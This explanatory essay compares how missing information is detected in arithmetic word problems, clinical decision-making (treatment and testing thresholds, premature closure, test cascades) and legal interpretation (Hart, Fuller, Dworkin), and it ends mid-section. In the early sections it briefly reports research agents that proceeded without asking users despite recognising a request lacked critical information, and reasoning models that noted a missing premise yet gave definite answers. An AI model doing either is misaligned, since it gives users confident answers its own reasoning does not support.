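# Does skill at spotting missing information in arithmetic carry over to medicine and law?

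## What it means for a question to lack information

A question lacks information when the facts given allow more than one answer. The plainest examples come from school arithmetic, where deleting a number from a word problem usually makes it unsolvable. Doctors and lawyers routinely work with incomplete cases, but they often have to decide anyway, and how much information is enough depends partly on how serious a mistake would be. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer incomplete questions as if nothing were missing. Researchers have tried to train them not to, largely with mathematics problems, because there it is possible to prove that the deleted number was needed. A model or student that has learned to notice a missing number in a word problem may or may not notice a missing blood test or a missing date in a contract dispute.

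### When the facts fix one answer

In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a question q as answerable if its context c (the facts stated along with it) supports exactly one answer. They write this as |F(c, q)| = 1, where F(c, q) is the set of answers that c supports. If the set is empty or has several members, the question is underspecified.

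Ana buys 3 boxes of pencils and gives away 5 pencils. How many are left? The question has no single answer because it doesn't give the number of pencils in a box. Ana has 25 left if each box holds ten and 31 if each holds twelve. The box size is a *missing premise*, a fact without which the remaining facts don't determine one answer. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) create many of the test questions in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* by removing a premise from a problem that has exactly one answer. They discard any problem that a reader could still solve.

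Fan and colleagues count only the answers that the premises logically force. Ana's facts force no number, so their count is zero. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the values that remain possible, which for Ana are 1, 4, 7, 10 and so on without end. Neither count is one, so Ana's question lacks information by either method, though counting possible values is easier to picture.

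The number of pencils Ana has left depends on the unstated number in each box, but other questions about the same story can be answered without knowing that number. If every box holds at least two pencils, she started with six or more, so at least one is left after she gives away five. (The story comes close to guaranteeing this condition, since three boxes of one pencil would not have given her five to give away.) She also can't share the remaining pencils equally among three friends, whatever the box size. If each box holds n pencils, she has 3n − 5 left, and dividing that by three always leaves a remainder of one.

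*Questions*, Charles Cross and Floris Roelofsen's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a theory that Groenendijk and Stokhof published in 1984, in which a question divides all the ways the world might be into non-overlapping groups, one for each complete answer. The question is answered once the facts rule out every group but one. "How many are left?" puts every box size in its own group. "Is at least one left?" puts every size from two upward in the same group, so learning which of those sizes is correct would add nothing. *Sufficient information* is information that settles the question asked, whatever the unstated facts turn out to be.

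Some questions lack more than one fact. Huang and colleagues call a set of unstated facts sufficient if learning them would settle the question, and they measure how much is missing by k, the size of the smallest such set. For "How many are left?" k is 1. If the number Ana gives away is also missing, k is 2. But k is a worst case, because the number of questions needed can depend on the answer. In their guessing-game example, the player knows only that an animal can swim, which leaves a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Telling all four apart takes three facts (gills, eggs, feathers), but if the animal has gills, one question is enough.

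All of this assumes that information is either sufficient or not. Clinicians usually have to judge sufficiency by degree, weighing probabilities against the consequences of acting, waiting and being wrong. In law, the rules can leave an outcome open even when every fact is known.

### Questions that fail for other reasons

Many questions have no good direct answer even though no fact is missing. Of these, people most easily confuse ambiguous questions with ones that lack a premise. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) separates the two by the stage at which the difficulty arises. A reader first has to turn the words into a definite problem and then has to solve it. Ambiguity arises in the first step. Suppose a question reads, "Ana buys three boxes of ten pencils and Bea buys two. She gives away 5. How many does she have left?" The answer is 25 if "she" means Ana and 15 if it means Bea. Either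 reading gives a solvable problem, unlike the original pencil question.

A question with a false premise is a different case. Cross and Roelofsen give the example of asking whether there was a quorum at a meeting, which presupposes that the meeting took place. If it did not, neither yes nor no is right, and further details would not help. The useful reply is to say that there was no meeting.

Other questions can't be answered by anyone. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) collected such questions, including whether there are any aliens in the universe. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of tests of when models decline to answer, offers the criterion that such a question would stay unanswerable even if the asker supplied more details. However, a question that nobody can answer now may be answered later. The Riemann hypothesis,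 a famous conjecture tied to how the prime numbers are distributed, was unsolved until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, working with the model Claude, proved it in a form that computers can check (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof didn't require a missing fact about numbers, because the axioms had always supported exactly one answer and mathematicians had lacked only the derivation.

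A model can also lack knowledge that others have. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes this from a question that lacks information. A model that reads "twelve to a box" and then multiplies incorrectly has all the information it needs.

Test sets often blur these distinctions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) uses a collection of "unanswerable" mathematics problems made in five ways, which include deleting key information, introducing unrealistic conditions and removing the question. Fan and colleagues made some of their problems by swapping questions, so that a story about Paco eating cookies ends by asking how many pencils "she" has. A model could catch that one by noticing that the story contains no pencils, without doing any arithmetic. All these problems call for the same outward behaviour, but Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Knowing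 When Not to Answer* that questions can do so without sharing anything inside the model, so a good score on a mixed set is weak evidence about missing premises in particular.

### Noticing a gap, judging it, responding to it

Handling missing information well takes at least three abilities: noticing that something is unstated, judging whether it matters to the question or decision at hand, and responding sensibly. Someone who has one of these abilities may lack the others. Researchers usually use the term *detection* for recognizing that needed information is missing, which combines noticing and judging.

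Judging is the easiest of these to overlook. In *ClinDet-Bench*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) object that most tests assume a missing fact should always prevent an answer, and they build medical cases where it sometimes shouldn't. One example is the CHADS₂ score, a points system for stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. An earlier stroke counts two points; heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more count one each; a total of two or more means high risk. Suppose the notes leave out whether the patient has diabetes. As in the pencil problem, whether the omission matters depends on the case. A patient with an earlier stroke already has two points, so it doesn't affect the risk category. A patient whose only recorded risk factor is high blood pressure, and whose other items are all known to be absent, has one point,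 so diabetes determines whether the total reaches two.

Saying "I don't know" is only one way to respond, and often a poor one. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes asking, which makes sense when the user can fill the gap, from declining, which fits a clear question whose answer the model doesn't know. A third option is to answer conditionally. *ConditionalQA* (2021) tests this with questions such as whether someone can get a benefit, where the reply must list any condition that the person's account doesn't mention. *Chain of Condition* (2024) calls an answer deterministic when that list is empty and conditional otherwise. For Ana, the conditional answer is "3n − 5, where n is the number in a box", which is as much as anyone could work out. *Abstention* covers any reply that declines to give a definite answer, including one that names the gap or asks for the missing fact. *Rewarding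 Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in the same broad way, although some other researchers keep it for outright refusals.

A model can detect that information is missing and still respond wrongly. Gu and colleagues describe models that note a missing premise in their written reasoning but still give a definite final answer. They call this the *detection-to-abstention gap*. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, saw a similar problem in research agents, models that search for sources and write long reports. These agents often carried on without asking the user, even when they recognised that a request lacked critical information.

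The three abilities, noticing, judging and responding, probably carry over unequally. In arithmetic, noticing is fairly mechanical, because the calculation itself shows which quantities it needs. Some medical questions are also word problems with a number removed. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner whose dog has been prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram, and who asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. But when a doctor never ordered a test, nothing in the notes shows that it is missing, and only someone who knows medicine will notice. Judging depends on the field as well, since one needs the scoring table to see that the diabetes entry does not affect the answer. Responding looks the most portable, because a sentence like "I would need to know the box size" can be adapted to any subject. For the same reason, a model could learn to produce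 such sentences without learning when they are warranted.

### Two ways to be wrong

*Abstention recall* is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. *False abstention* is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. On a test with 100 questions of each kind, a model that abstains on 80 of the unanswerable questions and 5 of the answerable ones has an abstention recall of 80% and a false abstention rate of 5%.

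A model that refuses every question has a recall of 100%, but it is useless because its false abstention rate is also 100%. A model that abstains at random on half the questions gets about 50% on both measures. Any model that abstains without regard to the question will have nearly equal rates, however often it abstains, so the gap between the two shows whether a model can distinguish questions that lack information from those that don't.

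Researchers also compute recall differently. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), gives a formula whose denominator also includes wrong answers to *answerable* questions. Suppose the model with 80 correct abstentions also gets 10 of the answerable questions wrong. Its recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%, on the plain definition and 80 out of 110, or about 73%, on the survey's formula.

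Researchers also have to decide what counts as abstaining. Models usually reply in free text, and a second model classifies each reply as abstaining or not. The classifier that Kirichenko and colleagues use was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. Tsvilodub and colleagues gave their human participants two buttons, "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable". Participants could tell from the buttons that a question might lack information, a hint that a model gets only if its instructions include one.

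The two measures can miss a shortcut that matters directly for transfer. If every answerable question in a test is complete, a model can score perfectly on both measures by abstaining whenever a quantity is unstated, without judging whether that quantity is needed. To detect this shortcut, the test needs questions like "Is at least one left?", which the model should answer even though some information is missing.

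### How models learn when to answer

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, then train it further. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they show it questions paired with the replies they want and adjust it to make such replies more likely. In Ana's case, the desired reply might be that the story doesn't give the box size. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own attempts, each attempt is given a score, or reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The reward is *checkable* when a procedure can verify it, for instance by comparing the final number with an answer key. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained, often with checkable rewards, to write out long reasoning before it answers.

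The reward affects how such a model responds to missing information. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that the reward typically depends only on whether the final answer is accurate. If all the training problems are solvable, "I can't tell" then scores zero, the same as a wrong number, while a guess is sometimes rewarded. Gu and colleagues mix in problems with missing premises and give the model a point for abstaining on them. They also subtract a point when it abstains on a problem it had enough information to solve, which discourages it from refusing everything.

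## When a clinician has enough information to act

Doctors often treat patients whose symptoms and test results fit several diagnoses. The standard theory of when this is reasonable comes from the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* dates the first version to 1975, when they described a probability of disease at which a doctor has no reason to prefer either treating or not treating. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they extended the idea to patients who could still have a test.

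### The treatment threshold

Suppose a patient may have a disease, there is one treatment for it, and no further test is available. The doctor can go wrong by leaving a sick patient untreated or by treating a healthy one. Let B be the benefit of treatment to someone who has the disease: how much better off that person is with treatment than without it, side effects included. Let H be the harm of treatment to someone who doesn't have the disease. If the probability of disease is p, treating gains pB on average and loses (1 − p)H, so it is worthwhile when

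pB > (1 − p)H, or equivalently p > H / (H + B).

The fraction on the right is the treatment threshold. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write it as 1 / (1 + B/H), which shows more clearly that only the ratio of benefit to harm matters. The threshold is 10% if the benefit is nine times the harm, and 50% if the two are equal.

Doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung (both examples come from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*). The threshold for treatment can also vary widely within one disease. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Boyles and colleagues asked clinicians in South Africa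 about hypothetical patients with HIV who might have tuberculosis. The clinicians' choices implied a threshold of 79.6% for a stable hospital patient and 3.4% for an unstable one. The threshold was close to zero for an unstable patient with possible tuberculous meningitis.

A doctor can have enough information to act for one patient but too little for another whose disease is just as probable. This is *graded sufficiency*, unlike the all-or-nothing sufficiency in arithmetic.

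### When a test is worth doing

Usually the doctor can also look for more evidence, though tests are sometimes wrong. A test's *sensitivity* (Se) is the share of people with the disease who test positive. Its *specificity* (Sp) is the share of people without the disease who test negative. Suppose the doctor will treat only if the test is positive. Compared with treating nobody, this gains p × Se × B from the sick patients who test positive and loses (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × H from the false alarms. Compared with treating everybody, it avoids (1 − p) × Sp × H of needless harm but gives up p × (1 − Se) × B, because some sick patients test negative. Setting the gain equal to the loss in each comparison gives two probabilities:

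testing threshold = (1 − Sp)H / [(1 − Sp)H + Se × B]

test-treatment threshold = Sp × H / [Sp × H + (1 − Se)B]

A doctor should test only when the probability of disease is between the testing threshold and the test-treatment threshold. The doctor should withhold treatment below that range and treat without testing above it.

In this example, a patient has a 40% probability of disease, and the test for it has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The units of benefit and harm below are invented, and only their ratio matters.

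| | Safe treatment | Risky treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if the patient has the disease | 9 | 9 |
| Harm if the patient doesn't | 1 | 9 |
| Treatment threshold | 10% | 50% |
| Range in which testing is worthwhile | 1.4% to 33% | 11% to 82% |
| Best action at 40% | Treat now | Test first |

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, explains the difference. Of 100 such patients, 40 have the disease and 60 don't. The test is positive for 32 of the 40 and for 6 of the 60, so a patient with a positive result has the disease with probability 32/38, or 84%. It is negative for the other 8 sick patients and 54 healthy ones, so after a negative result the probability is 8/62, or 13%. With the risky treatment, 84% is above the 50% threshold and 13% is below it, so the result determines what the doctor does. With the safe treatment, both figures are above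 the 10% threshold, so the doctor would treat either way.

The *value of information* is how much the expected outcome improves if the doctor learns something before choosing. Giving all 100 patients the risky treatment would do 180 units more harm than good (40 × 9 − 60 × 9), so without a test the doctor should treat nobody. Treating only the patients who test positive gains 234 units (32 × 9 − 6 × 9), which makes the test worth 2.34 units per patient. With the safe treatment, treating everybody gains 300 units and treating only those who test positive gains 282. The doctor does better to treat everybody regardless of the result, so the test has no value for this decision. The doctor therefore has enough information to act given the tests that exist, although a perfect test would still be worth 0.6 units per patient because it would spare the 60 healthy patients a needless treatment.

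Real tests can also fail to change a decision. In an example published by National Academies Press, the probability of heart disease is 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. A doctor who would treat at either probability does not need the test to decide on treatment.

These calculations leave out any harm from the test. If the test were a biopsy whose pain and complications did the average patient 3 units of harm, it would not be worth doing even with the risky treatment, because the result is worth only 2.34 units. De Rooij and colleagues note that this mostly affects patients whose probability of disease is barely above the testing threshold, for whom waiting may be better.

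Whether to test also depends on the patient's preferences. If a patient minds the side effects of the safe treatment twice as much as the table assumes, the harm rises to 2, and the benefit falls to 8 because sick patients have side effects too. The treatment threshold is then 20%, so a negative result, which leaves a 13% probability, would be a reason not to treat. This patient should have the test, although a patient with the same symptoms and the same 40% probability who minds the side effects only as much as the table assumes should not.

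The formula works only when the disease is distinct from the bad outcome that treatment prevents, a limitation Djulbegovic and colleagues set out in detail. For example, if someone who has had a blood clot is deciding whether to stay on blood thinners, and "the disease" means another clot, the formula counts the clot twice, once in the probability and again in the harm. Djulbegovic and colleagues suggest treating the diagnosis as certain and comparing the risk of another clot with the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of clots it prevents. If the drug prevents 80% of clots and causes bleeding as serious as a clot in 2% of patients, it is worth taking when the risk of another clot is above 2.5%.

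### Missing data, limited knowledge and chance

The patient with the blood clot already has a diagnosis, but what will happen next is uncertain. Han, Babrow and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty in health care*, distinguish three sources of uncertainty. This case involves the first, *probability*, as when a treatment has a 20% chance of helping. The second is *ambiguity*, where the information about the probability is unreliable or inadequate, so that the best anyone can say is "10 to 30%". The third is *complexity*, such as a set of interacting risk factors that is hard to understand. They also classify uncertainty by what it concerns and by who has it, since a doctor may be unsure of something that the patient takes as settled.

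Ambiguity in this sense includes both a scan that nobody has ordered and a disease that nobody has studied, which call for different responses. Some older taxonomies help to separate these cases. *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine* (Bhise, Rajan and colleagues, 2017), a review of the field, describes Fox's distinction between gaps in a doctor's own learning and gaps in medical knowledge. Beresford added the difficulty of applying findings about populations to one person.

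If data about the patient are missing, someone can ask a question or run a test. If knowledge is limited, the doctor can consult a colleague or a textbook, but may find that the research doesn't exist. If the outcome is a matter of chance, there is nothing to look up. Of these three cases, only missing patient data closely resembles the deleted number in a word problem.

*Communicating uncertainties when disclosing diagnostic test results for (Alzheimer's) dementia* gives clear examples from recordings made in memory clinics. One clinician tells a patient that there is "too little information yet to determine what is going on". Another tells a patient with mild cognitive impairment that about half of people with that condition develop dementia within three or four years. About half of the clinicians' expressions of uncertainty were like the second, about a future they couldn't predict. That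 uncertainty now looks like chance, but it would become a matter of missing data if a later blood test could tell which patients would develop dementia.

*Navigating the uncertainty* describes a critique by Pomare and colleagues, who reviewed 94 articles and concluded that Han's categories of uncertainty overlap in practice. They also wanted to add categories for uncertainty about ethics and about how the health system works.

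Bhise and colleagues examined 123 articles on diagnostic uncertainty and found that none defined the term. They propose defining it as a clinician's perception of being unable to explain the patient's problem accurately. By that definition, a doctor who feels sure of the wrong diagnosis has no diagnostic uncertainty, whereas a premise can be missing without anybody noticing.

### Stopping too early

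*Premature closure* means that a clinician stops considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber and colleagues (2005) studied 100 diagnostic errors, 33 of which involved a death. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and lack of knowledge was an uncommon one.

More recent hospital records look similar. Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, reviewed 347 admissions in Switzerland and found a diagnostic error in 52 of them, or 15%. In 40 of the 52, doctors considered the right diagnosis late or not at all, and in 31 they ordered a necessary test late or not at all. These counts depend a good deal on judgement. The two reviewers disagreed at first about 48 admissions and eventually classed 32 of those as errors.

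One of their cases shows how information can be missing on a ward. A patient had a history of extensive blood clots, and doctors had paused the patient's blood thinner while planning a bowel procedure. Three days later the patient had sharp chest pain when breathing in, then became short of breath and feverish. The team suspected pneumonia, saw no sign of it on a chest X-ray and decided to observe. Later that day the patient fainted, and a CT scan found clots in both lungs. The facts that pointed to a clot were already in the record when the team decided to observe, but nobody had yet ordered the scan.

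Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tried to observe premature closure directly. They gave 58 medical students 12 written cases, some with a striking but misleading detail. In one, a man with liver cirrhosis had once had surgery for prostate cancer, which tempted students to diagnose a recurrence. When the detail came early, average accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the students spent about 11% less time per word on the case. When it came at the end, accuracy fell to 0.17 with no significant change in reading time. This fits the idea that students settled on a diagnosis and then skimmed, although the researchers acknowledge that students may instead have read on mainly to confirm it. The researchers had told the students to work quickly and said that first impressions are often right, which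 probably made the effect larger.

Unlike the hospital team, these students had the relevant facts in front of them. Premature closure can therefore mean failing to seek a fact or failing to use one, and only the first is a failure to detect missing information. Al Essa and colleagues also disagree with Graber's group about the role of knowledge. They cite earlier experiments in which misleading details had no effect on doctors who knew the features that distinguish similar diseases. If they are right, a general habit of looking for gaps would not be enough to prevent this error.

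Missed diagnoses can harm patients. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* (2025) reports that, for a group of emergency conditions, the 30-day death rate was 15.6% among patients with a possible earlier missed diagnosis and 14.8% among the others. The comparison is observational, so some of that difference may have other causes.

### Testing too much

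A doctor who responded to every gap by ordering a test would also harm people. Tests often turn up something unrelated to the reason for ordering them, and the finding can lead to more tests and treatment. Doctors call this a *cascade*. *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey* (Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 376 American internists. Nearly all had seen a cascade, and about 87% said one had harmed a patient of theirs. They mostly meant worry, treatment burden and cost, but 16% reported physical harm. Most of the doctors (91%) had also seen a cascade lead to an important and treatable finding, but 31% saw fruitless cascades at least monthly, while only 15% saw useful ones that often.

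These figures come from doctors' memories, and fewer than half of the eligible doctors replied. Insurance claims at least confirm that cascades happen. *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing* found that routine heart tracings and urine tests in healthy older Americans were associated with further tests and procedures. Some cascades are dangerous. In a journal editorial, Hickner mentions an 85-year-old man who nearly died of bleeding after a cascade ended in a liver biopsy.

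A test's downsides include any cascade it causes, but this is easy to leave out of the calculation because the formulas above count only a correct or incorrect result for one disease. A scan can also reveal a harmless growth elsewhere. *Neoplastic Incidentalomas in the Emergency Department* (2026) estimates that 15 to 20% of the possible tumours found by accident on emergency scans may have been overdiagnosed, meaning that finding them would not have benefited the patient.

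### Acting while the diagnosis stays open

*Emergency Medicine Resident Perceptions About the Need for Increased Training* cites an estimate that at least 37% of patients discharged from emergency departments leave with no diagnosis beyond a symptom, such as chest pain. Discharging them can be good care if the doctor has ruled out the immediate dangers.

*Watchful waiting* means delaying treatment while checking how the illness develops. Some doctors call it the test of time, and the threshold model can treat it as a test. Suppose that, in the risky-treatment example, doctors had no laboratory test but could separate sick patients from healthy ones equally well by observing them for two days. Waiting would then be worth 2.34 units per patient, minus the harm from the delay. That harm is usually small for a sore throat, but an unstable patient with possible meningitis could die, which is why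 the threshold for treating is close to zero.

Waiting is safer when the doctor tells the patient which warning signs to look for and what to do if they appear. Doctors call this advice a *safety net*, and *Patient and clinician experiences of uncertainty in the diagnostic process* (Meyer and colleagues, 2021) lists it among the main ways of managing uncertainty. For example, a patient sent home with an unexplained fever is safer if they know to go straight to hospital if they develop a stiff neck. A delayed antibiotic prescription, the subject of *How, why and when are delayed (back-up) antibiotic prescriptions used*, works in a similar way, because the patient takes it to the pharmacy only if the illness gets worse or fails to improve.

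Such plans resemble the conditional answer "3n − 5, where n is the number in a box". The doctor doesn't know how the illness will go, but can say what to do in each case. Unlike the formula, the plan relies on the patient at home to recognise the warning sign and act on it.

### Do doctors think in probabilities?

An obvious objection is that hardly any doctor does the calculation. Reid, Lane and Feinstein (1998) interviewed 300 practising American physicians for *Academic Calculations versus Clinical Judgments*, and only 8 said they used Bayes' rule formally. Doctors also tend to estimate probabilities badly. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked 553 primary care practitioners how likely a person with a positive test is to have a disease that affects one person in 1,000, if the test detects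 every case but is falsely positive in 5% of healthy people. The median answer was 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, because testing 1,000 people would produce one true positive and about 50 false positives. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* found similar overestimates among 414 doctors in Istanbul.

AHRQ, the US government's health care research agency, argues that the model describes how doctors should decide, and that mistakes like these are a reason to teach it. It also points out that clinical training in probability is lacking. But this argument doesn't help much if doctors decide in an entirely different way.

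Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, written cases in which the ratio of benefit to harm varied. Fewer chose to treat as the ratio fell, as the threshold model predicts. A version of the model that combined calculation with intuition and anticipated regret matched their choices better than the original. However, the researchers had told participants the probability above which treatment was justified in the basic version of each case, so the study is weak evidence about what doctors do unprompted.

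The survey by Morgan and colleagues is also less damning than it first looks. It measured how far each practitioner changed their estimate after a test result, and for some tests they changed it by about the right amount. Their starting estimates were too high (80% for a typical pneumonia case, where the evidence suggests 25 to 42%), but they lowered them roughly as much as they should have after a negative chest X-ray. For other tests the change was badly wrong. For example, a negative mammogram typically left their estimate of the chance of breast cancer unchanged.

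Their pneumonia case also shows how the model can help without precise numbers. After a positive X-ray, 551 of the 553 practitioners would prescribe antibiotics, and after a negative one 401 still would. For roughly seven in ten, the X-ray made no difference to the prescription. Treating after a negative result may even have been right, since the evidence puts the probability of pneumonia at 10 to 19% in that case, which is high enough to justify a sufficiently safe drug, but then the X-ray wasn't needed for this decision.

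A more serious problem is the lack of agreement on where the thresholds are. For tuberculosis, de Rooij and colleagues found that the calculated treatment threshold is about 2 or 3%, while most doctors say they wouldn't treat below 20 to 50%. Regret seems to explain part of the difference, because doctors find it worse to cause a death by needless treatment than to allow one by withholding treatment. In a small study in Rwanda, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, but when asked directly, the same participants gave a threshold of 52.5%. At a probability of 15%, treatment would be justified under the formula, but most of these doctors would withhold it, without disputing any fact about the patient. The model can describe that disagreement precisely, but it can't settle how much weight regret deserves.

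### What remains of the missing premise

The clinical counterpart of a missing premise is an unknown fact whose possible values would call for different actions. Much as with Ana's pencils, a doctor can check for one by going through the values the unknown might take and seeing whether the response changes. A test result changes what the doctor should do about the risky treatment but not about the safe one.

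Checking whether there is enough information is much harder in medicine than in a word problem. The doctor has to know which tests exist, how often they are wrong, what the treatment does and how much this patient minds the side effects, and little of that is in the notes. Getting the missing fact may also injure the patient or take longer than the patient can safely wait.

The doctor can't always leave the question unanswered, either, because withholding treatment is also a choice that can cause harm. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as the link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and the decision to act or not. Someone who has learned from word problems to give no answer until the facts allow only one would correctly say that nobody knows whether the patient at 40% has the disease. But if they applied the same rule to treatment, that patient would go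 without a safe drug that is probably worth taking.

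## What facts and rules leave open in law

Courts, like doctors, often have to act without all the facts. But even a lawyer who knew all the facts might not know who should win, because the rules may fit the case badly or support both sides.

In the standard example, the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but Hart thought it debatable whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars.

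Suppose a park bans vehicles, and everyone agrees that the ban covers motor scooters but not kick scooters. If a warden's note says only that someone was fined for riding "a scooter", a reader can't tell whether the fine was lawful, but could find out by looking at the scooter. This is a *factual gap*, an unstated fact on which the outcome depends. Now suppose the warden fines a skateboarder. A court could learn the board's weight, its speed and how many people were nearby, and still not know whether a skateboard counts as a vehicle. This is an *interpretive gap*, an outcome that the rules leave open even when every fact is known.

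"Every fact" here means every fact about the event. If a higher court has already held that skateboards are vehicles, a lawyer who hasn't read the decision is missing a piece of legal knowledge, which they can look up in a library.

In law, one often has to interpret the rule before one can tell which facts are missing. If "vehicle" means anything with a motor, the warden's note leaves out whether the scooter has one. If it means anything that could injure someone on foot, the note leaves out the scooter's speed and weight instead. Word problems differ because the calculation shows which quantities are needed.

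People sometimes mistake a gap in the facts for a defect in the rules. In *On the Indeterminacy Crisis* (1987), the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum discusses the example of someone walking a dog. This doesn't seem to break any law, but a sceptic could reply that the owner might have jaywalked or left a mess on the pavement. Solum answers that this reply defeats itself, because if the sceptic has to add facts to make the case doubtful, the law was clear and the description was incomplete.

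### Hart's penumbra and Fuller's truck

Hart argued that interpretive gaps are unavoidable. People can't make general rules without general words, and a word like "vehicle" communicates something only because it has standard instances that nobody disputes, which Hart called the core of its meaning. But new things keep turning up that share only some features of the standard instances. Neither the facts nor logic alone can settle whether the word covers these things, so a person has to decide. Hart called this area of doubt the *penumbra*. In later work he called the general feature of rules that produces it *open texture*.

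The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller attacked the idea of a core. He imagined people who want to put a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet Fuller thought that nobody could tell whether the rule excluded it without asking what the rule was for. Schauer (2008) points out in *Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller probably disagreed little with Hart about the penumbra. He objected to the claim that language alone can make a case clear.

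If Fuller is right, gaps are harder to notice than Hart's examples suggest. "He brought a truck into the park" looks like a complete description of a violation, and only someone who thinks about the rule's purpose would ask whether the truck was there as a monument.

### Does every hard case have a right answer?

Hart's account implies that judges in the penumbra have to choose, because the law hasn't already settled the case. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin disagreed. Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer?*, imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, Tom sues to enforce it, and the community is deeply divided over whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious. Few of the legislators had thought about it. Dworkin argues that the case may well have a right answer all the same:

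1. If the contract is valid, the judge has a duty to enforce it. If it isn't, the judge has a duty not to.
2. Lawyers treat "not valid" as the plain denial of "valid". A legal system could create a third category, such as an "inchoate" contract that judges may enforce or not as they think best, but lawyers don't talk as if theirs had done so.
3. One of the two answers is therefore correct, unless something about the case prevents either from being true.
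4. Vague wording doesn't prevent it, and neither does silence from lawmakers or disagreement among lawyers.

The argument depends mostly on its last step. On vagueness, Dworkin replies that a statute's effect depends on rules of interpretation as well as on its words. For example, courts could adopt a default rule that if it isn't true that a contract is sacrilegious, they must treat it as not sacrilegious. Tom would then win, even though "sacrilegious" would be as vague as before.

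Silence from lawmakers seems a better reason to think a legal question has no answer, especially to legal positivists, who hold that law exists only because of human acts or decisions. Dworkin replies that if a contract is valid exactly when lawmakers have ordered judges to enforce contracts like it, then it is not valid when they haven't, so their silence produces an answer. A positivist can avoid this conclusion by holding that a legal claim is false only if lawmakers have decided against it, an idea Dworkin illustrates with a literary game.

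Some Dickens scholars agree to discuss David Copperfield as if he were real. Under their strictest rules, they may call a statement about him true only if Dickens said it or committed himself to it, and false only if he denied it or committed himself to denying it. Many statements are then neither true nor false. Under looser rules, they may also assert whatever best explains what Dickens did say. They can then argue about whether David had an affair with his schoolfriend Steerforth, and one side may have the better case. But they can't assign David a blood type, because nothing in the novel bears on it.

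A word problem with a missing premise resembles the strict game, since the solver may assert only what the text forces. Dworkin thinks law resembles the looser game. He holds that the right answer in Tom's case follows from the best justification of the settled law, judged by how much of that law it fits and how good it is as political morality. If he is right, a lawyer would be wrong to refuse to answer just because the legal texts do not force a conclusion.

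Dworkin argues that a legal question can have a right answer even when competent lawyers who know all the facts disagree about it. Many people feel that it can't, but he says this assumes that a claim can't be true unless someone can prove it to every rational person. In his view, the players of the looser game have no reason to accept that assumption. They can have good grounds for preferring one reading of David without being able to compel agreement.

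Critics can object to Dworkin's standard for choosing between justifications of the law. Two justifications might fit the law about equally well, and a moral sceptic will deny that either is morally better. Dworkin accepts that ties are possible but thinks they must be extremely rare in a legal system with as much settled law as the American or British one. He says his opponents would need a philosophical argument for moral scepticism or some other kind of moral indeterminacy, and that nobody has provided one. He admits he hasn't shown that nobody could.

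The American legal philosopher Brian Leiter argues in *Legal Indeterminacy* (1995) that the more political and moral theory one counts as part of the law, the more contestable any supposedly correct outcome becomes. *Indeterminacy and Good Faith* notes that Dworkin and the philosopher Joseph Raz disagree about whether an answer that depends on morality is a legal answer at all.

Dworkin's view is still a minority one. In *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, Capps (2025) describes a broad consensus among legal scholars that the law fairly often runs out, but tentatively rejects it, arguing that neither vagueness, silence nor contradiction makes the law run out. Even if they are right, a correct answer that nobody can identify with any confidence is of little use to someone who needs advice. Leiter accordingly counts a case as easy only if people can be justified in saying *which* outcome is correct.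 A lawyer could accept Dworkin's argument and still tell Tom that the outcome is uncertain.

### Can a judge justify any result?

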